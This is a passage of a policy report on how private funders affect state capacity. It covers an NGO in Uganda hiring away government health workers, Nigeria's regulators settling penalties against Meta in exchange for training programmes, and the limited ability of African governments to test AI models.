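In villages that already had a government worker, the NGO hired that person about half the time. These villages ended up with more health workers on average, yet fewer households received any care. The figures imply that the share of households receiving care from both an NGO worker and a government worker rose by about 15 points (26.4 − 25.2 + 13.8).

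### Infant deaths

Deserranno and colleagues then separated the villages where the NGO hired the government worker from those where it hired somebody else.

| Village | Households receiving any care | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| No government worker at the start | Up 33.4 points | Down 83.7 |
| NGO hired the government worker | Down 23.7 points | Up 63.6 |
| NGO hired a second person | Up 7 points, not statistically significant | Down 39.4 |

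The bottom two rows are weaker evidence than the top one because the NGO did not choose whom to hire at random. For example, the villages where it hired the government worker were smaller. The researchers adjusted for village size, wealth, access to clinics and other differences, but still treat this split as descriptive.

These effects also look too large, although their direction is much easier to believe. Villages with no health worker of either kind had about 117 infant deaths per 1,000 births, and those with only a government worker had about 40, or 77 fewer. Subtracting another 39.4 for a second worker would leave almost no infant deaths, in a country where the national rate was 66.

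Taken at face value, the figures do show how much depends on the share of villages where the NGO hired the state's worker. Call that share *p*. Among villages that had a government worker, the extra deaths and the lives saved cancel out when

63.6 × *p* = 39.4 × (1 − *p*),

which gives a *p* of about 38%. The NGO's actual share was between 39% and 47%, depending on the measure, so it did roughly no good on balance in these villages. In the villages that had started with nobody, it did a great deal of good. The programme as a whole therefore probably saved lives while reducing the state's health workforce, and a funder who looked only at the total would not have noticed the loss.

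### Why the same person did less

When the NGO hired a government worker, the village kept the same person, so a lack of skill can't explain why care got worse. Deserranno and colleagues point to commission, because the NGO paid its workers for selling products and not for giving care. Separate survey data suggest that the NGO's workers in Uganda spent 21% to 37% of their time on free health services. For someone working 13 hours a week, that is about three to five hours, while government volunteers in a similar area worked about ten hours a week.

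The people who moved may also have cared more about money. In another part of Uganda, government workers who applied to the NGO were 14 percentage points more likely than non-applicants to say that earning money was the most important feature of a new job. This evidence comes from different places and is partly self-reported, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

The state could not repair the damage because it often didn't know that workers had left. Local health centres were supposed to replace them, but most had too few staff even to keep track of departures. The NGO had no central list of villages to avoid.

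The NGO's hiring may also have hurt public schooling. In villages that had no government health worker, the NGO's arrival reduced the chance that the local school had opened at all in the past week by 5.2 percentage points, from about 89%. This is probably because the NGO gave part-time work to teachers, who were among the few educated people there, but the researchers had no data on the teachers themselves.

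The journal version of the study, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025), emphasises how many skilled people a village has. The NGO often hires the government's worker in villages where skilled people are scarce, but where there are more of them, it hires someone else and adds to what the government provides.

### From health workers to regulators

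The NGO in Uganda hired government workers because they were the best candidates. It was not a company under government oversight, and it had no reason to want a weaker health service. A company that hires away the government inspectors who check it gains their labour, but it also has fewer people checking it and learns how the remaining inspectors work. The Ugandan study can't show how often companies do this or why.

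An inspector who joins an auditing firm loses the power to demand documents or take an employer to court, whereas a nurse who joins an NGO can still treat a child. The public may therefore lose more when an inspector leaves than when a health worker does. However, most regulators pay salaries and know when someone resigns, so they are better placed to replace an inspector than health services are to replace a village health worker.

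Private employers can draw staff away from the state wherever skilled people are scarce and the private employer pays more, and both conditions are common. Deserranno and colleagues cite figures from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month from the government and $583 from an American NGO. Rich countries have the same problem with rarer skills, as when Resolution's founders and several colleagues left the AI Security Institute.

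A regulator that loses staff can still get more done than before if the private programme makes the remaining staff productive enough. If *h* of its *n* specialists are hired away, each of those left must increase their output by a fraction *h*/(*n* − *h*) to make up the loss. In an agency of ten that loses three, the other seven must each do 43% more. Good private test results might save them enough time to do this, but only if the agency receives the results and can trust them.

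The factory programmes seem to have taken few staff from the state, since the studies report no loss of inspectors to private auditors. The programmes helped the state regulate when they led employers back to a public rule that had some force, such as Czech overtime law or the Indonesian wage process. Where the rule had no force, as with temporary contracts in Indonesia, factories could satisfy both the private programme and the labour office without changing anything. In Guadalajara, the private system gave workers faster results, but the courts that had failed them remained as slow as before.

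Deserranno and colleagues recommend that NGOs coordinate with governments, keep better records of where everyone works and set pay with the local labour market in mind. Better records would be cheap and would have prevented some of the harm in Uganda. Holding down NGO pay is harder to defend when the government pays its workers nothing, because it protects the public service at the expense of poor people who could earn more. A donor could instead help the government pay its health workers, but would have to commit the money for long enough that they kept their wages when the donor's priorities changed.

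## Technology companies and the regulators of Nigeria and other African states

Nigeria's regulators have accepted help from American technology companies. They have also ordered one of those companies, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, to pay more than $250 million. In 2025 the data protection regulator gave up a $32.8 million penalty as part of a deal in which Meta promised to support a two-year programme of training, research and public education.

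### Two regulators with wide powers

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission enforces a 2018 law on competition and consumer rights. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission got its present powers from a 2023 Act. It is legally independent and can monitor how organisations handle personal data, investigate them and impose sanctions.

The data regulator delegates some of its work to private firms, which it licenses as "data protection compliance organisations". Companies and public bodies hire these firms to check and advise them. The firms therefore have the same reason to be lenient as other auditors whose clients pay them.

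Like Tanzania's medicines authority, the data regulator relies on fees. The fee a bank pays to file a compliance report can cover the cost of reviewing it, but investigating a foreign platform takes years of staff time and may bring in no money.

### What the companies gave

In 2024 Meta, Google, Microsoft and two United Nations agencies, UNDP and UNESCO, gave $3.5 million for the first stage of Nigeria's AI programmes, according to *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (Ozibo, 2025). The total is not broken down by donor, so the companies' share could be nearly all of it or very little. Nothing suggests that either regulator received any of the money.

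Companies have since promised much more. NCAIR (2026), the government's centre for AI and robotics, lists ₦3 billion (about $2.1 million) from Google's charitable arm and grants of up to $25,000 from Meta for start-ups. Microsoft and the government plan to train four million Nigerians in AI and other technology skills over five years. Most of this support produces programmers, new businesses and future customers. A regulator may later recruit some of the trainees if it can match what companies pay.

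One item on NCAIR's list did go to a regulator. With Microsoft's support, the training organisation Data Science Nigeria taught officials at the data regulator about AI, data governance and privacy. The regulator posted about the course on 17 April 2025. NCAIR credits the course with strengthening the institution but gives no evidence of what officials did differently afterwards. Data Science Nigeria's founder was also in charge of the list's content, so he was partly responsible for the praise of his own organisation's course.

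Representatives of Google, Meta and Microsoft had also jointly met the data regulator's head, Vincent Olatunji, to offer expertise, training and regular exchanges of views, as Aimuengheuwa reported on 12 February 2025 in *Google, Meta, Microsoft*. Olatunji welcomed the offer and asked that it follow the regulator's plan for 2023 to 2027. The next step was to form a working group. At the time, the regulator had been investigating Meta for almost 17 months.

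### Who drafted the AI strategy

Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment* claims that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy, but cites no evidence. The government says that about 120 Nigerian experts wrote the first draft at a workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024, and that wider consultation followed. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, describes the strategy as "led by government" with contributions from industry, universities and foreign partners.

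Industry took part, and three companies gave money for AI programmes in the same year. Neither fact shows that a company wrote or changed any of the text. The drafting claim may refer loosely to the $3.5 million, which Ozibo says was for rolling out the programmes.

The companies' influence may be greater now that the strategy needs money. Ozibo cites a study of African AI policy which found that Nigeria's strategy had no explicit budget lines and relied on outside partners. Without a budget, donors can choose which projects go ahead. Company donors would probably fund training courses before an agency to inspect their products.

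### The $220 million penalty

Nigeria's consumer regulator ordered Meta and WhatsApp to pay $220 million on 19 July 2024. It had started looking into Meta in 2020, and its joint investigation with the data regulator took 38 months, Channels TV (2025) reported. ABC News' *Nigeria fines Meta $220 million* describes "multiple and repeated" violations, including sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation.

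The regulator also objected that Meta treated Nigerians worse than people in countries with similar rules (Eboh and Bala-Gbogbo, 2025, *Nigerian tribunal upholds $220 million fine against Meta*). This argument suits an agency with few technical staff, because officials can compare the privacy choices Meta offers in Europe and in Nigeria without inspecting its software.

Meta and WhatsApp appealed, disputing both the findings and the legal basis. On 25 April 2025 a tribunal rejected the appeal and approved how the consumer regulator, the FCCPC, had conducted its investigation. In its statement on the ruling, the FCCPC thanked its lawyers for their skill in assembling the evidence.

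Besides the fine, the order included remedies that ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, called far-reaching in *Meta decision a vital step for competition and safeguarding rights*. The group thought the case notable because the regulator treated data protection as part of fair competition.

WhatsApp threatened to leave Nigeria over the penalty. The consumer regulator dismissed this as a pressure tactic, according to Technology Times' *Meta $220M Fine in Nigeria*. If WhatsApp had left, Meta would have lost a very large market, and Nigerians would have lost services that many use for work.

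The dispute continued after the appeal. In September 2026, more than two years after the order, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the consumer regulator, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

### How the data regulator gave up its penalty

The data regulator opened its own investigation of Meta on 20 September 2023. It issued final orders on 18 February 2025, days after the three companies had offered to work with it. It found that Meta had not obtained people's specific consent to use their data for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on what they do online. The orders included a $32.8 million "remedial fee", about 55 cents for each of the more than 60 million Nigerians the case concerned.

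Meta went to court, but on 4 March a judge refused to suspend the orders while he considered the case. Later that month the company filed a full challenge, arguing that the regulator had denied it a fair hearing. On 3 October, the day the court was due to give its decision, the parties announced that they would settle. They completed the agreement on 30 October, and the court approved it on 3 November.

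The terms stayed out of public view until the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies. allAfrica's *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026) republished its comparison of the orders and the settlement:

| Subject | Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay $32.8 million | Pay the regulator's legal fees |
| Behavioural advertising | Get express and specific consent immediately | Rely on "an appropriate lawful basis" |
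| Data sent abroad | Stop unless the regulator approves | Provide safeguards |
| Data about people who don't use Meta's services | Stop collecting it from users | No specific promise |
| Effects of Meta's algorithms | Assess the impact on human rights and democratic development | Meet the Act's general requirements for assessments |

Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer, pointed out that the law already required most of what Meta promised. The settlement therefore gave Nigerians little they were not already entitled to. They also lost the assessment of Meta's algorithms, which would have given the regulator useful information it probably could not get alone.

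The regulator disputes that it cancelled the penalty. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, told TheNigeriaLawyer that Meta had paid part of the money to the government and that joint projects had replaced the rest. The regulator has not disclosed the sum. According to Premium Times, the certified agreement required no payment except legal fees. Both accounts could be true if Meta paid under some other arrangement, though a receipt would be stronger evidence of payment than the spokesperson's statement.

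The regulator and Meta ran joint privacy campaigns on Facebook in January and February 2026, and worked together to translate the data protection law into local languages. In June the regulator launched the Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection, the two-year programme Meta had promised. allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026) describes plans to train companies' data protection officers and the licensed compliance firms, and to inform vulnerable groups about their rights.

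The training could be valuable, since many organisations still don't understand basic data protection standards, according to Israel Boboye, who works at a Nigerian journalism centre. But the original orders already required Meta to provide educational videos and programmes with partners the regulator approved. Nigeria could have had both public education and the $32.8 million if the courts had upheld the orders.

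The programme is also expected to support research and policy on cross-border data transfers and platform governance. Meta had just been fighting the regulator over these subjects, so agenda-setting is a particular risk.

At the launch, the regulator said that "nothing in this settlement limits the Commission's independent statutory powers". The agreement leaves the regulator free to act on future violations, but the regulator also promised not to "initiate new proceedings or issue new orders" about the matters in Meta's lawsuit. If Meta continues a practice from the original case, the company could argue that the settlement protects it.

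### What private lawsuits added

A Lagos judge has since ruled on behavioural advertising, the central issue in the settled case. A legal rights group and five individuals applied to the court soon after the settlement, and on 25 September 2026 the judge held that Meta had violated their privacy by profiling them for adverts without a lawful basis. Meta had argued that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). The judge rejected that argument, which leaves Meta less room to decide for itself what counts as "an appropriate lawful basis".

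Olumide Babalola, a trustee of the legal rights group, was one of the winning lawyers. In an earlier analysis of the settlement, he recalled that many people had expected the regulator's case to produce a landmark African judgment. His own case has partly done so, although the judgment comes from a court of first instance and Meta can appeal.

The applicants had asked for $200 million and received $100,000, about 0.3% of the penalty that the regulator gave up. An award of that size will not deter a company like Meta. The court also ordered Meta to file a sworn statement by 20 November that its Nigerian operations comply with the law, and this order may matter more. The regulator's staff are best placed to check that statement.

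Private lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for a regulator. The same month, a court in Delta State dismissed a $25 million privacy claim against Meta because the applicant had not provided enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). A regulator can demand records of how a company processes personal data, which an individual user can rarely see.

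### Did the help soften enforcement?

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date | Company support | Enforcement against Meta |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Data regulator opens its investigation |
| 2024 | Three companies and two UN agencies give $3.5 million | Consumer regulator imposes $220 million penalty (July) |
| February 2025 | Google, Meta and Microsoft offer to work with the data regulator | Data regulator imposes $32.8 million penalty |
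| April 2025 | Data regulator posts about Microsoft-backed training | Tribunal upholds the $220 million penalty |
| October 2025 | Meta promises to support data protection work | Data regulator gives up its orders |
| June 2026 | The two-year programme begins | |
| September 2026 | | Meta negotiates over the $220 million |

Gifts and offers did not prevent either penalty. The Microsoft-backed training probably did not help the regulators impose them, because both regulators had issued their orders before the data regulator posted about the course. Meta was the company under investigation, so Microsoft's support is weak evidence about Meta's influence.

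The settlement clearly softened enforcement, but Meta's support was only one possible reason. Another is that the data regulator might have lost in court. In June 2026 a judge struck down a ₦60 billion penalty that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company. Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* reports that the advertising regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing. Meta had also accused the data regulator of denying it a fair hearing.

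A simple calculation shows when a cautious regulator would settle. Let *F* be the penalty, *p* the chance that it survives in court, and *S* the value of what the company offers instead. A regulator that considers only this sum will settle if

*S* > *p* × *F*.

If Nigeria had a 50% chance of winning, the $32.8 million penalty had an expected value of $16.4 million. Settling was better for Nigeria only if Meta's payment and projects were worth more than that. Outsiders can't check whether they were, because neither the payment nor the cost of the two-year programme is public.

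The calculation leaves out the effect on other companies, which may now expect to negotiate their penalties too. Tracy Keshi, who manages a programme on technology and governance in Nigeria, warned of this precedent, although she saw it as progress that the regulator could obtain commitments from such a large company. The calculation also assumes that the regulator values every dollar equally, wherever it goes. If a fine goes to the treasury while a training programme helps the regulator's work, the regulator's managers have a reason to prefer the programme even when it is worth less to the country.

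Political support for tough enforcement was also uncertain. Dosekun said the data regulator wanted "to promote businesses, not to spoil businesses". allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026) reports that a presidential aide drew criticism for publicly defending the judgment against the advertising regulator. The aide may have thought the judge was right, but regulators may hesitate to fight a foreign investor if they doubt the president's office will support them.

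The Nigerian evidence suggests that company support did not exempt companies from enforcement, but it gave the regulator something to accept in place of a penalty. The consumer regulator's negotiations will test this again. That regulator is in a stronger position because it has already won an appeal, so a settlement that trades most of the $220 million penalty for training and publicity would be harder to justify by the risk of losing in court.

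A lawyers' association has threatened to sue the data regulator, arguing that it had no authority to reduce the penalty. A lawsuit could produce a rule for future settlements. A sensible rule would require the regulator to publish the terms at once and to keep any training programme separate from what a company pays to settle.

### Training for other African authorities

Google has paid for work with data protection authorities in other African countries through the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with a team of 13. Its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a training toolkit on AI accountability, impact assessment and dispute resolution. Google also commissioned model rules for cooperation on cross-border data and for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

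The report lists this work under the same heading as a white paper on cloud policy. Google sells cloud computing, and data protection authorities help decide when an organisation may store personal data on servers abroad. Officials could learn a great deal from a toolkit that still presents foreign storage as normal. Authorities could guard against this by having a lawyer with no technology clients review the material before they use it.

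Meta's public policy team commissioned a different report from a group of experts, on how countries in Africa, the Middle East and Turkey could align their AI rules. Aligned rules are cheaper to comply with for a company that operates in many countries. They can also help small states, which would otherwise have to write their own from scratch, so the companies' interest in alignment is not a reason to reject it.

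The center also has public funders. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office pay for the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the center runs with the University of Cape Town. The hub studies whether AI systems work reliably and how to protect them from attack. In one project, it works with community organisations to record harms to women and girls, a subject few model developers would choose first.

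Public money makes the hub less dependent on AI companies, but it comes from Britain and Canada, whose ministers could cut it for reasons that have nothing to do with Africa. Because the field has few specialists, the hub also relies partly on the organisation that Google and Meta hired. A ministry that wants a second opinion on the Google toolkit may therefore find that the obvious reviewers helped to write it.

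Researchers at the center still criticize technology companies. One, Ayantola Alayande, told the news site Rest of World that Anthropic's AI partnership with Rwanda lets somebody else "absorb the cost of adoption" for the company. He accepted that Rwandans would gain training and perhaps better public services. But the center does not list Anthropic as a partner or funder, so his remark is weaker evidence of the center's independence than equally blunt criticism of Google would be.

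### Can African governments test advanced models?

Any African government can test a model that is already on sale, but companies decide who may test it before then. Anthropic gave no African government access to Mythos for safety testing. Kenya was a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, which gives it a way to learn from other governments' tests, although the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

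African governments also lack computing power. The continent has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to iAfrica. This makes it hard to run large open models locally. For models that run on the developer's servers, the shortage matters less than permission and trained staff. A paper by the Global Center on AI Governance and others found significant gaps in safety infrastructure and the ability to govern AI.

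The lack of AI laws is a further obstacle. Ozibo reports that no West African country had passed a law specifically on AI by late 2025. Data protection law can fill part of this gap, as Nigeria's regulator showed when it ordered Meta to assess its algorithms. But it covers only systems that use personal data, and it was not written for risks such as AI helping people develop biological weapons.

African regulators could still run some tests better than Britain or the United States. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Hausa, and a Nigerian team would be more likely to notice. If a regulator put 1,000 questions to five models in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, it would receive 15,000 answers. If one reviewer checked 100 answers a day and was paid $60 a day (both figures are invented), the review would take 150 days and cost $9,000, plus the price of using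 the models.

Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be a small part of the $3.5 million that the companies and UN agencies gave in 2024. Nigeria already has some of the skills, since it launched its own language model for the three languages in 2025. Tests like these would give Nigeria evidence that did not come from the developer, though they would not reveal what a company does with unreleased models.

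### Dependence and the terms of help

*Pushing Back from Big Tech* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that Africa's four largest technology economies have all drafted AI strategies in which they admit depending too heavily on the American companies Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released their drafts since January 2025. South Africa published one with the same conclusion, but withdrew it in April 2026 because the AI tools used to help write it had invented citations.

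Nigeria's strategy names the companies as a threat to the country's security, which they would be unlikely to do if they had dictated it. This counts against the stronger claims that the companies control Nigeria's policy. But a government can easily admit that it depends on companies, and a strategy without a budget cannot reduce that dependence.

Some governments have gone beyond writing strategies and refused foreign terms. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected health agreements linked to the United States that would have moved their citizens' data abroad. A planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya stalled when the government would not commit to buying as much computing as Microsoft and its partner, G42, wanted. Kenya kept its money and its freedom to choose a supplier, but it went without the data centre.

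Building local facilities may not solve the problem. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, argues from research in Kenya that pursuing digital independence can deepen dependence. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, has described how this happened in North Africa when some countries built data centres and then hired outside companies to run them, which made it difficult to change supplier. A regulator could become dependent in the same way if it owned its test results but relied on one developer's tools to produce them.

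The main argument for accepting company help is the lack of alternatives. Nigeria's AI strategy has no budget of its own. Officials whom companies train in how AI systems work also keep that knowledge after the course ends. Training a regulator is closer to Hsieh's duty to support just institutions than running a private service is. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, does not think African countries can become totally independent of foreign AI suppliers. She wants them to have stronger control over sensitive data, better rules for public purchasing and clearer accountability for foreign companies.

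Pan African Review warns that free computing and training from companies do not make up for their lobbying, and that the danger is greater where regulators are weak. Its example is Brazil, where the government removed content recommendation systems from the high-risk category of a proposed AI law after lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google. It calls for regulators to have dedicated public funding and competitive pay, and for governments to publish the full terms of their partnerships with companies.

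Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures, and it would have made a difference in Nigeria, where the public learned the terms of the Meta settlement about five months after the court approved it, and only because journalists obtained the papers. Competitive pay is much harder to offer, since a government that cannot fund its AI strategy will struggle to outbid Google for a specialist.

African countries could also share experts and negotiate together. Hilda Barasa, a policy adviser at the Tony Blair Institute in Kenya, favours regional cooperation on AI infrastructure because no country has enough work to justify building its own. She also warns that coordination is expensive and that each government is tempted to make its own deal. Nigeria could impose two large penalties on Meta partly because the company stood to lose access to the data of more than 60 million people. A country with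 two million users would have far less bargaining power alone, and would also be the most likely to need the free training.
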